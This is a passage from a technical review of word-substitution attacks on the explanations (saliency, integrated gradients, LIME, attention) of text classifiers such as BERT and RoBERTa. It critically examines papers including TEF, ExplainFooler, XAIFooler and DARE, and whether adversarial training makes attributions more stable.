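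Ivankay and colleagues ran their experiments on five datasets: AG's News (news items in four classes), IMDB and MR (film reviews), Yelp ratings, and a collection of real and fake news articles that average 919 words. On each dataset, they trained a convolutional network, an LSTM (a recurrent network), an LSTM with attention, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They attacked gradient saliency and IG on all six models, and attention weights on the four that have them. Their baseline was a random attack, which picks words and synonyms at random but applies the same filters.

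TEF lowered the correlation between old and new scores more than random swaps did on every dataset, classifier and attribution method. No architecture was clearly more stable than the others under saliency or IG. Attention weights were more stable in the Transformers than in the LSTM, although BERT's later layers were less stable than its earlier ones. In the two examples that open the paper, which are presumably more striking than typical cases, a few swaps lowered the correlation of IG scores to −0.07 and 0.18 while the classifier's confidence barely changed.

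An ablation shows that most of TEF's strength comes from trying up to 15 substitutes per word and keeping the most harmful one. The attack lost little strength when it visited the words in random order but still chose the best synonym. When it kept the original order but chose synonyms at random, it did only slightly better than the fully random attack.

A real attacker may not know which classifier or attribution method the target uses. Ivankay and colleagues therefore computed altered texts for one pair of classifier and attribution method and tested them on other pairs. With about 10% of the words replaced, some of these transferred texts lowered the average correlation by about 0.4 more than random swaps did, though by much less than a direct attack did.

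They also tried an attack that needs no queries to the target when it is run. They ran TEF on half of the test data, for all their classifiers and attribution methods, and ranked the replacements it chose most often for each word in a list for each dataset. The AG's News list begins with "reuters" to "goldman", "said" to "avowed" and "new" to "nouvelle", and the IMDB list with "movie" to "cinematographic". The attacker goes down the list and makes every replacement that applies, up to the allowed share of words. On the other half of the data, this lowered the correlations more than random swaps did. They call the attack semi-universal because the list is fixed but the swaps depend on which listed words a text contains. Building the list beforehand still took a great many queries to the classifiers.

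### ExplainFooler and the centre of mass

Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, developed a similar attack, ExplainFooler, at about the same time. It ranks words by their effect on the prediction instead of the attribution: it deletes each word in turn and puts first the one whose absence changes the classifier's output most. It then tries up to 50 neighbours per word under similar filters and looks for the altered text that maximises one of two quantities. One is the ordinary Euclidean (L2) distance between the two lists of scores. The other is the shift in their centre of mass, where

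$$\mathrm{LOM}(I) = \frac{\sum_t t \, i_t}{\sum_t i_t}$$

and $i_t$ is the score of the token at position $t$. This "location of mass" is the average position in the sentence, weighted by importance.

The second quantity does not reliably show whether an explanation has changed. Suppose an attack changes the scores of a five-word text from (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5) to (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The highlighted words are entirely different, but the centre is at the middle word both times, so the shift is zero. IG scores can also be negative, which can bring the denominator close to zero and move the centre almost anywhere.

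One of their examples is the SST-2 fragment "a sometimes tedious film", which DistilBERT labels negative. The attack changes it to "a sometimes exasperating film", then "a sometimes exasperating flick", then "a occasionally exasperating flick". The label stays negative throughout, while the centre of mass of the IG scores moves by 0.82, 0.92 and 0.95 positions. But the classifier's confidence also drops from 0.98 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 at which the label would change, and this is a good reason for the explanation to change too.

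Sinha and colleagues report that rank correlation falls by over 20% when the attack changes fewer than 10% of the words. In SST-2, where sentences average about 19 words, that usually means a single word. They also recorded the correlation for altered texts that they picked at random from those satisfying the constraints. For IG on the two ordinarily trained models (they attacked an adversarially trained BERT as well), with under 10% of words changed, the Spearman correlations were:

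| Dataset and model | Random choice | Largest L2 distance | Largest shift in centre of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| AG's News, DistilBERT | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| AG's News, RoBERTa | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Integrated gradients (IG) has no sampling noise, so the correlation is 1 when the text is unchanged. Averaged over the six rows, choosing word swaps at random lowers it by 0.20, and choosing them by L2 distance lowers it by 0.29. Random permitted swaps therefore account for most of the fall, and on IMDB with DistilBERT the optimisation adds almost nothing. The advantage of L2 distance is clearest on SST-2, where the correlation for DistilBERT drops to 0.31, against 0.47 for random choice, when the attack may change 40% to 50% of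 the words.

The RoBERTa results partly answer the objection about near ties. The model's average confidence stayed at 0.98 even after four swaps, yet its IG rankings changed about as much as DistilBERT's when few words changed. The LIME results are harder to use because Sinha and colleagues ran it with only 500 samples, which leaves a lot of sampling noise. Their paper also prints the same SST-2 figures in two tables, once as rank correlations and once as overlaps of the top half of the words, so at least one table must be wrong.

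### Substitutes from a language model

A synonym table lists the same neighbours for a word in every sentence, so TEF can turn "press the delete key" into "newspaper the delete key". Ivankay and colleagues published TransformerExplanationAttack (TEA) in December 2022, along with the ratio $k$. TEA replaces the table with a masked language model, a network that fills in blanks. It ranks words as TEF does, blanks out the important ones and takes 15 suggestions for each from DistilBERT. In the same example, TEA produced "hit the delete key".

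Querying a language model separately for each word roughly doubled the running time, so TEA blanks out several words at once. For a 100-word text with up to 15 words to replace, this takes three queries instead of 15. With this shortcut and the smaller DistilBERT, TEA ran about as fast as TEF.

Ivankay and colleagues compared the two attacks on the same five datasets, with 16 combinations of classifier and attribution method. TEA changed the attributions more, and its altered texts were at least as similar to the originals as TEF's were. TEA's estimates of $k$ were about 30% to 50% higher than TEF's for most combinations when sentence encoders measured the distance between texts, and 50% to 150% higher when perplexity was the distance. The perplexity comparison favours TEA by design, since one language model (GPT-2) scores how natural the text is and another proposed TEA's words.

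Fluent substitutes can also be less faithful to the original. A masked language model is given the words around the blank but not the word it has to replace, and TEA, as published, has no synonym filter to catch mistakes. Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) tried a similar approach with BERT in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, but dropped it because the suggestions often fitted the sentence while being unrelated to the original word. This is how "streak" became "steelers" in the football report.

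### Misspelling, inflecting and deleting

Synonyms are only one way to alter a text without changing its meaning much. Atmakuri and colleagues used four kinds of alteration to attack IG on a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, testing them on the 872 validation sentences of SST-2. A greedy search could alter up to about 30% of a sentence's words. An attack succeeded if the predicted label stayed the same and the cosine similarity between the IG scores for the original and altered sentences fell below a threshold.

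| Alteration | Average words altered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 1.8 | 86.0% |
| Synonym | 1.6 | 67.1% |
| Inflection | 2.0 | 39.5% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 32.1% |

The misspellings came from a collection of common human errors or, for words not in the collection, from keyboard slips such as "astoumding". Inflection changes a word's form but not its stem, for example from singular to plural or from one tense to another. IG withstood most of these changes, and it withstood deletion best. Deleting the least important word succeeded for only 7% of sentences, and deleting two succeeded for 65 out of 755. Atmakuri and colleagues conclude that IG is largely robust to deletion.

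The comparison is less informative than it appears in the table, because the alterations hit different words. Misspelling changed the word with the highest score, while deletion removed the words with the lowest. Removing a word that had almost no influence should leave the other scores alone, so deletion was an easy test for IG. Misspelling was a harsher test because it can change which words the classifier relies on. A classifier that has never seen "astoumding" breaks it into unfamiliar pieces and may get little from it. If it still predicts "positive", it has probably relied more on the other words, and a faithful attribution would reflect this. Atmakuri and colleagues also suggest that the scores spread to other words because the most important one was misspelt.

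### XAIFooler and the noise in LIME

Burger and colleagues designed XAIFooler, an attack on LIME, to address two weaknesses of ExplainFooler, which uses few LIME samples and can replace the top-ranked words. XAIFooler does not replace the top $k$ words of the original explanation, where $k$ is 5 for IMDB, 3 for a dataset of patients' symptom descriptions and 2 for a dataset of tweets labelled for gender bias. It goes through the other words in order of their effect on the prediction and replaces each with the synonym that most reduces the new explanation's rank-biased overlap with the original explanation. It may replace up to 10% of the words, or three words in short texts.

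In one example, XAIFooler changed "gets worse" to "becomes worse" and "regularly" to "consistently" in a patient's description of a skin rash. The predicted diagnosis did not change, but "joint" (in "joint pain") fell from third to eleventh place in the explanation. On that dataset, LIME's sampling noise alone produced average rank changes of 1.3 to 3.1.

The experiments included this noise as a baseline. Averaged over three datasets and three classifiers (DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa), XAIFooler changed the ranks of the top words 128% more than noise did. It also scored 101% higher on lost rank correlation, and the share of top words that remained on top was 14.63% lower. Its margins over a version of the attack that used L2 distance instead of rank-biased overlap were only 22%, 16% and 3.15%.

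For BERT on IMDB, 83% of LIME's top five words stayed in the top five with noise alone, and 72% stayed after an XAIFooler attack. On average, the attack pushed out about half a word more than noise did. This makes LIME's ranking noticeably less reliable, but a reader would still see mostly the same words at the top.

An attack modelled on ExplainFooler, which maximised the shift in the centre of mass, had even less effect. On IMDB with BERT, it changed the top ranks by 4.92 on average, compared with 5.66 for noise alone. Burger and colleagues observed that it often moved the centre by half the length of the text within a few word swaps without changing how the explanation ranked the words.

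XAIFooler sometimes succeeds because LIME treats repeated words as one feature and deletes all their occurrences together. In a tweet that already contained "thinking", the attack replaced "think" with a second "thinking". The feature then covered two words instead of one, and it rose from fifth place to first in LIME's ranking.

Two papers from January 2025 continued this work, and there appears to be no newer attack on the explanations of text classifiers. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm to search for the fewest word swaps that bring the similarity of two LIME explanations below a threshold. The algorithm varies and recombines candidate texts over many rounds, which lets it escape some dead ends of a greedy search. A single swap can be enough. When "play tennis" became "toy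 tennis" in a short text about dogs, the similarity dropped to 28.9% and "tennis" rose from seventh place to first in the explanation.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how similarity between explanations is measured. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) attacked LIME explanations of DistilBERT and varied only the similarity measure. On the symptom descriptions, when success meant a similarity of 50% or less, the attack succeeded in 98% of cases by the Jaccard index (the share of words that two lists have in common), but in only 8% to 24% by rank-biased overlap, depending on its weighting. By a measure they call Kendall's, it succeeded in 100%. The formula they give for that measure counts the positions at which the two lists differ, so moving a single word to the top can make every position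 count as changed.

The word swaps themselves cause part of the gap. If "puked" replaces "vomit" in the text and takes its place in the explanation, the Jaccard index counts one word lost and another gained, although a reader would see no difference. When the researchers gave partial credit for synonyms, the success rate fell from 98% to 8% under the Jaccard index and from 92% to zero under Spearman's footrule, which adds up changes in rank. It stayed at 24% under the version of rank-biased overlap that puts the most weight on the top words. TEF and ExplainFooler avoid this problem because they compare scores by position in the sentence.

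### Do the altered texts mean the same?

All these attacks rely on the assumption that the altered text keeps its original meaning. If the meaning changes, a changed explanation may be correct. The first example in the TEF paper shows how this assumption can fail. A news item that begins "romanians pitch rumsfeld on base location" becomes one that begins "romanians pitch clinton on base places", and further down "romania" becomes "rumania". "Rumania" is just a variant spelling, but replacing Rumsfeld with Clinton changes the meaning, because Donald Rumsfeld was the American defence secretary and the story is about where to put a military base.

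The correlation in that example fell to −0.07, and one or two changes of meaning could account for a drop that large. Suppose that, in a ten-word text, one name has a score of 1, five words have 0.1 and four have 0. An attack replaces the name with one that the classifier ignores, and the other nine scores stay the same. The Pearson correlation between the two lists is then −0.17, because the single large score dominated it. The Spearman correlation falls less, to 0.58. Correlating only the scores of the words that the attack did not replace would separate the two effects, and in this invented case the result would be 1. Neither Ivankay and colleagues nor Sinha and colleagues list this check among their measures.

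Ivankay and colleagues take the successful transfer of an attack as a sign that explanations are fragile in general, but it could also mean that the attack changed the text's meaning. A change in meaning would affect the explanations of every network, whereas a quirk in one network's gradients has no obvious reason to affect another's attention weights. The semi-universal list also suggests a change in meaning, since "goldman" is not a synonym of "reuters", nor "tar" of "oil".

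The researchers were aware of the risk and applied several safeguards. Each leaves a gap:

- **Synonym tables and part-of-speech filters** work on single words and miss the sense in which a sentence uses them. An older table, WordNet, gave Atmakuri and colleagues "endure year's taxes" for "last year's taxes". They switched to counter-fitted embeddings, which they found appropriate for most examples, but TEF used such embeddings too and found "clinton".
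- **Sentence encoders** can overlook a change of meaning, as they did with "steelers". For TEF, the similarity stayed above 0.7 in most cases. That is a low bar, given that "newspaper the delete key" scores 0.8 against its original. In long texts the score hardly responds to the choice of words at all: on IMDB with BERT, XAIFooler's texts averaged 0.89 and texts with random swaps 0.88.
- **Perplexity** can be low even for a false statement, provided the wording is natural. It does show that the wording of many altered texts is not. ExplainFooler raised the average on SST-2 from 131 to about 286 for DistilBERT, and XAIFooler raised it on the symptom descriptions from 12 to 49 for BERT.

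The attacks damage the text more as they aim for larger changes in the explanation. In their 2025 paper, Burger and colleagues print one patient's text at several levels of similarity between explanations. At 60%, "pain relievers" has become "agony relievers". At 30%, the patient has been "assuming headaches" and says that the relievers "don't appears to aiding much". Even then, the explanation ranks "headaches" first, with a weight of 3.06 against 2.80 originally, and the second-ranked word is still below 0.3, so a reader would take the same main point from either explanation.

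However, lost meaning cannot explain every change in attribution. "Hit the delete key" means the same as "press the delete key", yet the correlation of the attributions was −0.05, although a correlation over only four words is easily changed. Replacing "gets worse" with "becomes worse" also preserves the meaning, and it helped push "joint" down eight places in the ranking. Such pairs show that explanations of equivalent texts can differ sharply, but not how often this happens. Estimating the frequency would require having people judge which altered texts kept their meaning and counting only those.

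Even if an attack used only perfect synonyms, the classifier's reasoning might still have changed. Ju and colleagues find this possibility unsurprising, because if some small changes of wording can flip a network's label, others can alter its reasoning without changing the label.

Swaps that change a text's meaning are a particular problem when comparing two classifiers. They make both look less stable than they are, but the size of the error may differ because the swaps are tailored to each classifier. A fair comparison would therefore report how similar the altered texts were to the originals for each classifier, and also test both classifiers on one shared set of altered texts.

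## Whether adversarial training makes attributions more stable

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to hold its output steady near each training text. It seems natural that a function with a steady output should also have steady slopes, and that attributions computed from those slopes should be steady too. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Adversarial training limits how far the output moves when the input changes slightly.
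2. If the output moves little, its gradients are small.
3. If the gradients are small, they vary little between neighbouring inputs.
4. If the gradients vary little, the attributions are stable.

The idea came to text classification from image classification. *DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023) describes several image methods that smooth the classifier's decision boundary and, as a result, its gradients. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) goes further and argues that improving either robustness or explainability may improve the other. But steps 2, 3 and 4 all have gaps.

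### A steady output with unsteady slopes

Adding a ripple of $0.01\sin(200x)$ to the output of a classifier with a single input $x$ changes the output by at most 0.01, which hardly affects any training loss. But the gradient changes by $2\cos(200x)$, which swings from +2 to −2 over a distance of about 0.016. If the slope was 1 before, it now ranges from −1 to 3, so the same feature counts for the class at one point and against it at a nearby one.

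So step 2 does not follow from step 1. If the output moves by at most $\eta$ within a radius $\epsilon$, the average slope from the centre to the edge is at most $\eta/\epsilon$, but this does not limit the slope at any single point. Real networks may not contain ripples this fine, but the training objective doesn't rule them out.

In practice, embedding-space training should at least shorten the gradients at the training texts. Word-substitution training gives no similar reason to expect shorter gradients, because it constrains the output only at separate points (the original sentence and its altered copies), and a function can take the same value at two points with any slope at either. This limitation matters because the most direct experiments on text use word-substitution training.

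Step 3 holds for the absolute difference between gradients, because if no gradient in a region is longer than $G$, any two gradients there differ by at most $2G$. But the region has to contain both texts, and the ball used in embedding-space training is usually too small to include a synonym.

### Curvature matters more than slope

The change in the gradient between two inputs depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how quickly the gradient itself changes:

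$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) = \int_0^1 H(x+t\delta)\,\delta\;dt \;\approx\; H(x)\,\delta$$

The approximation holds for a short step $\delta$. A synonym swap is a long step, so it needs the integral, which averages the curvature along the line between the two texts. In the example above, the ripple's second derivative reaches $0.01 \times 200^2 = 400$, so a step of 0.001 can change the gradient by about 0.4. (In a ReLU network the Hessian is zero on the flat pieces, and the jumps at the creases do the same job.)

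Step 4 fails because cosine similarity, correlations and rank measures all ignore the overall size of the scores. For a short step, the angle $\theta$ between the old and the new gradient satisfies

$$\tan\theta \approx \frac{\|(H\delta)_\perp\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

where $\perp$ marks the part of $H\delta$ at right angles to the gradient. What counts is curvature relative to slope. Take a text of two words with one coordinate each, a gradient of (1, 0), and a small edit that adds (0, 0.1) to it. The cosine between the two gradients is 0.995. If training shrinks the first gradient to (0.1, 0) and leaves the curvature alone, the same edit gives (0.1, 0.1) and the cosine drops to 0.71. Training that reduced only the slopes would make this attribution *less* stable.

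Some methods come close to doing that. For a very small shift, the KL divergence that virtual adversarial training penalises is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \Big(\sum_c p_c\, \nabla \log p_c\, \nabla \log p_c^\top\Big)\,\delta$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. The formula contains first derivatives only. SMART, which uses a radius of $10^{-5}$ per coordinate, should therefore act almost entirely on slopes. A wider ball also puts some pressure on curvature, because the contribution of curvature to the change in output grows with the square of the radius.

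Averaging gradients, as IG does, does not always make attributions stable. With one input and a baseline of zero, completeness limits the effect of a ripple such as $0.01\sin(200x)$ on the IG score to 0.01. With two inputs, completeness fixes only the sum of their scores. For example, adding $0.01\sin\big(200(x_1-x_2)\big)$ to a classifier's output changes the IG scores at the point (1, 0.995) by 1.68 for the first input and −1.67 for the second. Moving the second input to 0.985 reduces the ripple's contribution to the first score to 0.09, although the output changes by less than 0.01.

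The argument works best for LIME. LIME fits its coefficients by least squares, so they are a linear function of the recorded predictions, and small changes in those predictions can cause only proportionate changes in the coefficients. But LIME records predictions on texts with many words missing, and ordinary adversarial training doesn't train on such texts. No such argument applies to attention weights, because two quite different sets of weights can produce the same output.

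A more promising argument concerns the gradient's direction instead of its size. Li and colleagues suggest, citing earlier work, that a robust model's gradient may point more directly towards the nearest decision boundary. If two neighbouring texts are closest to the same flat stretch of boundary, their gradients would then point the same way. Li and colleagues offer this only as a possible reason for their results on faithfulness and leave the geometry to future work. In theory, then, adversarial training could make attributions more stable, less stable or neither, and only experiments can show which.

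### Three biomedical classifiers under attack

The most direct experiments are in *DARE*, a later paper from the group behind TEF and TEA. Ivankay and colleagues used three datasets:

- Hallmarks of Cancer has 1,852 abstracts of biomedical papers, each with any number of ten labels. The classifier is BioLinkBERT, a BERT model pre-trained on biomedical text.
- Drug Reviews has 215,063 patients' reviews of medicines in five rating classes. The classifier is RoBERTa.
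- MIMIC-III has 59,647 discharge summaries from intensive care, averaging about 2,500 words, with the 50 most frequent diagnosis codes as labels. The classifier is Clinical-Longformer, which can read 4,096 tokens at once.

They trained one version of each classifier normally and another with A2T, which took its substitute words from a masked language model instead of a synonym table. For the first two datasets, they also trained an "attribution-trained" model, which was penalised for changes in its IG scores. They then attacked four attribution methods: gradient saliency, IG, attention and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

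Their attack, also called DARE, adapts TEA to specialist vocabulary. It ranks words by the gradient of the attribution distance, which takes less computation than masking each word in turn. For each high-ranking word, it takes up to five suggestions (three for MIMIC-III) from a masked language model and keeps the one that most increases the ratio $k$ of attribution distance to text distance. It may replace 5% of the words, or 0.5% in MIMIC-III, which is about 12 words in an average summary. If a text has several labels, the attack must leave the full set of predicted labels unchanged, and the attribution is summed over those labels.

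Some language models predict words in medical text much better than others. Ivankay and colleagues masked each word of their datasets and measured how often a model's top five predictions included the right word. DistilBERT, which TEA used, reached 73% on the cancer abstracts and 58% on the discharge summaries. The models they chose, PubMedBERT and Clinical-Longformer, reached 91% and 87%.

The cosine similarity between the attributions before and after the attack, with standard deviations, was:

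| Dataset and training | Saliency | DeepLIFT | IG | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallmarks of Cancer, ordinary | 0.67 ± 0.22 | −0.09 ± 0.22 | 0.06 ± 0.27 | 0.66 ± 0.14 |
| Hallmarks of Cancer, A2T | 0.81 ± 0.09 | 0.09 ± 0.22 | 0.46 ± 0.23 | 0.74 ± 0.14 |
| Hallmarks of Cancer, attribution-trained | 0.84 ± 0.08 | 0.24 ± 0.20 | 0.65 ± 0.26 | 0.86 ± 0.08 |
| Drug Reviews, ordinary | 0.89 ± 0.12 | 0.25 ± 0.32 | 0.48 ± 0.35 | 0.72 ± 0.18 |
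| Drug Reviews, A2T | 0.91 ± 0.12 | 0.36 ± 0.30 | 0.49 ± 0.34 | 0.78 ± 0.17 |
| Drug Reviews, attribution-trained | 0.93 ± 0.11 | 0.77 ± 0.28 | 0.86 ± 0.21 | 0.86 ± 0.12 |
| MIMIC-III, ordinary | 0.35 ± 0.27 | 0.08 ± 0.33 | 0.00 ± 0.37 | 0.70 ± 0.26 |
| MIMIC-III, A2T | 0.44 ± 0.32 | 0.12 ± 0.26 | 0.00 ± 0.45 | 0.76 ± 0.21 |

A2T raised the average in eleven of the twelve comparisons and left it unchanged in the other, but the size of the gain varied widely. IG gained 0.40 on the cancer abstracts, while the other eleven comparisons gained about 0.07 on average. IG gained 0.01 on one of the two larger datasets and didn't change on the other. Attribution training raised IG on Drug Reviews from 0.48 to 0.86, so IG scores on that dataset can be made much more stable than A2T makes them.

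The table is more reliable for comparing kinds of training than for comparing attribution methods, because even unrelated sets of non-negative scores, such as attention weights, have a cosine similarity well above zero.

The standard deviations are large, and Ivankay and colleagues don't say whether they describe the spread between texts or between the three rounds of their cross-validation. The cancer dataset has about 370 test abstracts, so if the spread is between texts, a gain of 0.40 is very unlikely to be chance. If it is between rounds, the gain is much weaker evidence, because it is less than twice either deviation.

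The largest gain in robust predictions and the largest gain in attribution stability came on different datasets, whereas they should have come on the same one if steadier predictions produced steadier attributions. On Drug Reviews, A2T raised accuracy under attack from 61% to 67% and more than halved the loss, yet IG's stability barely changed. On the cancer abstracts, the F1 score under attack (which combines precision and recall) rose only from 0.61 to 0.63, but IG's stability improved most. These results don't support the smoothness argument, though three datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

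The gain on the cancer abstracts may not come from the adversarial examples, because the training settings also differed. The ordinary model trained for 50 epochs in batches of 128, and the A2T model for 30 epochs in batches of 32. With about 1,100 training abstracts, the A2T model received more than twice as many updates. On MIMIC-III, the ordinary model's learning rate was forty times that of the A2T model. A cleaner experiment would add a control model trained with the A2T settings but no adversarial examples.

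### How much of the improvement is in the attributions

Ivankay and colleagues also report a constant, $k$, for which lower means more stable. A2T looks better by this measure, since $k$ fell in all twelve comparisons, including those where the cosine hardly changed. For IG on MIMIC-III, $k$ fell from 2.8 to 2.5, although the average cosine was 0.00 both times.

A calculation that is not in the paper explains this. Take the attribution distance as half of one minus the cosine, take the text distance as one minus the similarity of the two texts, and divide the printed averages:

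| IG | Attribution distance | Text distance | Ratio | Printed constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallmarks of Cancer, ordinary | 0.470 | 0.21 | 2.24 | 2.2 |
| Hallmarks of Cancer, A2T | 0.270 | 0.21 | 1.29 | 1.3 |
| Hallmarks of Cancer, attribution-trained | 0.175 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| Drug Reviews, ordinary | 0.260 | 0.08 | 3.25 | 3.3 |
| Drug Reviews, A2T | 0.255 | 0.09 | 2.83 | 2.8 |
| Drug Reviews, attribution-trained | 0.070 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.8 |
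| MIMIC-III, ordinary | 0.500 | 0.18 | 2.78 | 2.8 |
| MIMIC-III, A2T | 0.500 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 2.5 |

All eight ratios agree with the printed constants once one allows for rounding in the averages. (A few entries for the other attribution methods don't, which is unsurprising, since the paper defines the constant as an average of ratios and not a ratio of averages.)

On the cancer abstracts, the whole improvement under A2T comes from the attributions, because the text distance stayed at 0.21. On the other two datasets, almost all of it comes from an increase in the text distance. If that distance had stayed at 0.08 on Drug Reviews, the constant would have fallen only from 3.25 to 3.19. For DeepLIFT on MIMIC-III, the constant fell by a third, from 2.9 to 1.9, but the cosine rose only from 0.08 to 0.12, while the text distance grew from 0.16 to 0.23.

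A larger text distance can be a benefit, since the attacker had to make a more noticeable change to get the same effect. But the differences for IG are small. The similarity on Drug Reviews went from 0.92 to 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.09, and dividing by 0.08 makes a difference of 0.01 look like a 12% improvement.

The attacks also produced different texts for each model. One printed abstract reports that the protein thrombospondin-1 promotes the *invasion* of tissue by breast cancer cells. The version that fooled the ordinary model changes "invasion" to "growth" or "proliferation" in several places. Growth and invasion are separate hallmarks of cancer, so a good attribution should change. The version for the A2T model keeps "invasion" and replaces the protein with caveolin-1. Some of the difference between the models' scores may therefore reflect which words the attack changed,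 and Ivankay and colleagues don't report a comparison on the same altered texts.

The test also favours A2T because its models were trained on much the same kind of change that the attack makes. Training and attack took substitutes from the same language models, with the same number of candidates per word and the same limit on replaced words. It is unknown how the models would perform against misspellings or synonyms from a table.

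The attack's use of gradients to rank words probably matters less. If A2T flattened those gradients, the attack would be weaker against A2T models, and their attributions would look more stable than they are. But TEF lost little strength when it ranked words at random, so a poor ranking may not weaken the attack much.

Ivankay and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only robustness and assumed that the attributions reflect the model's behaviour to some extent. Attributions can become more stable while also becoming less informative.

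### An adversarially trained BERT without a control

The results in the ExplainFooler paper suggest that adversarial training makes attributions of text classifiers less robust, although *DARE* cites the paper as showing the opposite. Sinha and colleagues trained a BERT model on examples that TextFooler generated from all the training sentences of SST-2 and 10,000 training texts each from AG's News and IMDB. They then attacked its explanations along with those of an ordinary DistilBERT and an ordinary RoBERTa.

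With under 10% of the words changed, the Spearman correlations of the IG scores were:

| Dataset | Swaps chosen by L2: adversarially trained BERT | Swaps chosen by L2: lower of the other two | Random swaps: adversarially trained BERT | Random swaps: lower of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| AG's News | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| IMDB | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

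The adversarially trained model had the least stable IG scores on every dataset, even under random swaps, and a targeted attack widened the gap. With 40% to 50% of the words changed, its correlations under the L2 attack were 0.14, 0.18 and 0.12, while neither of the other models fell below 0.31. These figures may overstate its stability, because Sinha and colleagues count negative correlations as zero, and a model with low correlations presumably has more negative ones.

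Its predictions held up fairly well and were steadier than DistilBERT's, even though its explanations were less steady. After four swaps on SST-2, its average confidence was 0.91, compared with 0.82 for DistilBERT.

The results for LIME are mixed. On SST-2, with few words changed, the adversarially trained model was again the least stable under the L2 attack, scoring 0.57 against 0.64 and 0.59 for the other two models. On AG's News it was the most stable, at 0.70 against 0.65 and 0.58. LIME's sampling noise could account for differences of this size.

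These results do not show that adversarial training made the explanations worse, because Sinha and colleagues did not include an ordinarily trained BERT. The three models differ in size, pre-training and fine-tuning as well as in robustness, and BERT's IG scores might have been just as unstable without adversarial training. Sinha and colleagues conclude that explanations are fragile even for models with more robust predictions, which is a more modest claim than the one *DARE* draws from their work.

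### Embedding-space training and attention weights

There is even less evidence on embedding-space training. In *SEAT*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) propose a more stable kind of attention and use the embedding-space training of Miyato and colleagues as one of their baselines. They added an attention layer on top of BERT, trained it with and without this method, and measured how much the attention weights changed when they added random noise with a scale of 0.001 to a single word's vector, or replaced one randomly chosen word with its closest synonym.

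They measured the movement by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that don't overlap at all:

| Dataset | Noise, ordinary | Noise, adversarial | Synonym, ordinary | Synonym, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.024 | 0.085 | 0.628 | 0.004 |
| SST | 0.005 | 0.267 | 0.315 | 0.175 |
| Hate | 0.036 | 0.170 | 0.491 | 0.111 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.010 | 0.510 | 0.585 | 0.473 |

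Under noise, adversarial training made the predictions 35 to 69 times steadier but the attention weights less steady on all four datasets. Under synonym swaps, it made both steadier. A variant that restricts the shifts to directions between words gave the same pattern. Hu and colleagues report results under noise for two kinds of recurrent network, in which the attention weights became less steady in six of eight comparisons.

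One example from Hu and colleagues is the sentence "This film is just plain horrible". With slightly larger noise, the ordinary model's prediction switched from "negative" to "positive" and its attention changed by 0.024. The adversarially trained model still predicted "negative", but its attention changed by 0.078. They conclude that adversarial training stabilizes predictions but not attention.

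These numbers are hard to trust, although they would otherwise confirm that step 4 can fail. In the adversarially trained BERT, noise of 0.001 on one word moved the attention further than replacing a word did, on all four datasets. A movement of 0.510 is close to the maximum, which is hard to believe for such small noise. Some of the printed distances between predictions are above 2, although the paper's formula cannot give a value above 1. The adversarially trained model also has slightly different F1 scores on unaltered text in the two tests, so the tests may not have used the same trained model.

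The experiment also does not meet the earlier definition of a stability test, because the changes were random rather than chosen to do damage and the measurements include texts whose predicted class changed. Hu and colleagues tested only attention weights, so their results provide little evidence about saliency or IG.

Li and colleagues combine SMART-style virtual adversarial training with a penalty on the length of the gradient. Their check of "explanation robustness" compares copies of a model trained from different random starting points, so it measures agreement between models, not stability under changes of input. Across four copies, the average Jaccard overlap between two copies' top-ranked words, as ranked by gradient-scaled attention, rose from 0.36 to 0.49. Two random selections of a quarter of the words would have an overlap of about 0.14. The improvement may not come from the adversarial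 part, because the same training also pulls attention towards the IG scores, and Li and colleagues did not run this check on the two parts separately.

*Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2021) evaluates prediction performance, the correlation of attention with other measures of word importance, agreement with human annotations, and the effect of unlabelled data. None of these evaluations involves an attack on the attributions.

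No one appears to have published an attack on saliency, IG or LIME scores that compares an ordinary text classifier with one trained by FreeLB, SMART or standard virtual adversarial training. No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the A2T comparison in *DARE* either. There are probably no comparisons of ordinary and adversarially trained decoder language models, which can also serve as classifiers. Ivankay, Sinha, Hu and their colleagues all tested encoders or recurrent networks, and Li and colleagues leave models like GPT-3 to future work.

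## Training that penalises changes in the attribution itself

Ordinary adversarial training computes its loss only from the classifier's outputs, so any effect on attributions is a by-product. A more direct approach is to include a penalty in the loss for changes in the attribution. The attribution-trained models in *DARE* used such a penalty, and their IG scores were steadier than those of the A2T models.

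### The FAR objective

The penalty in *DARE* comes from a method for images. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, add to the classification loss the largest change in attribution that they can find near each training input:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big\{ L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\tilde{x}-x\| \le \epsilon} d\big[A(\tilde{x}), A(x)\big] \Big\}$$

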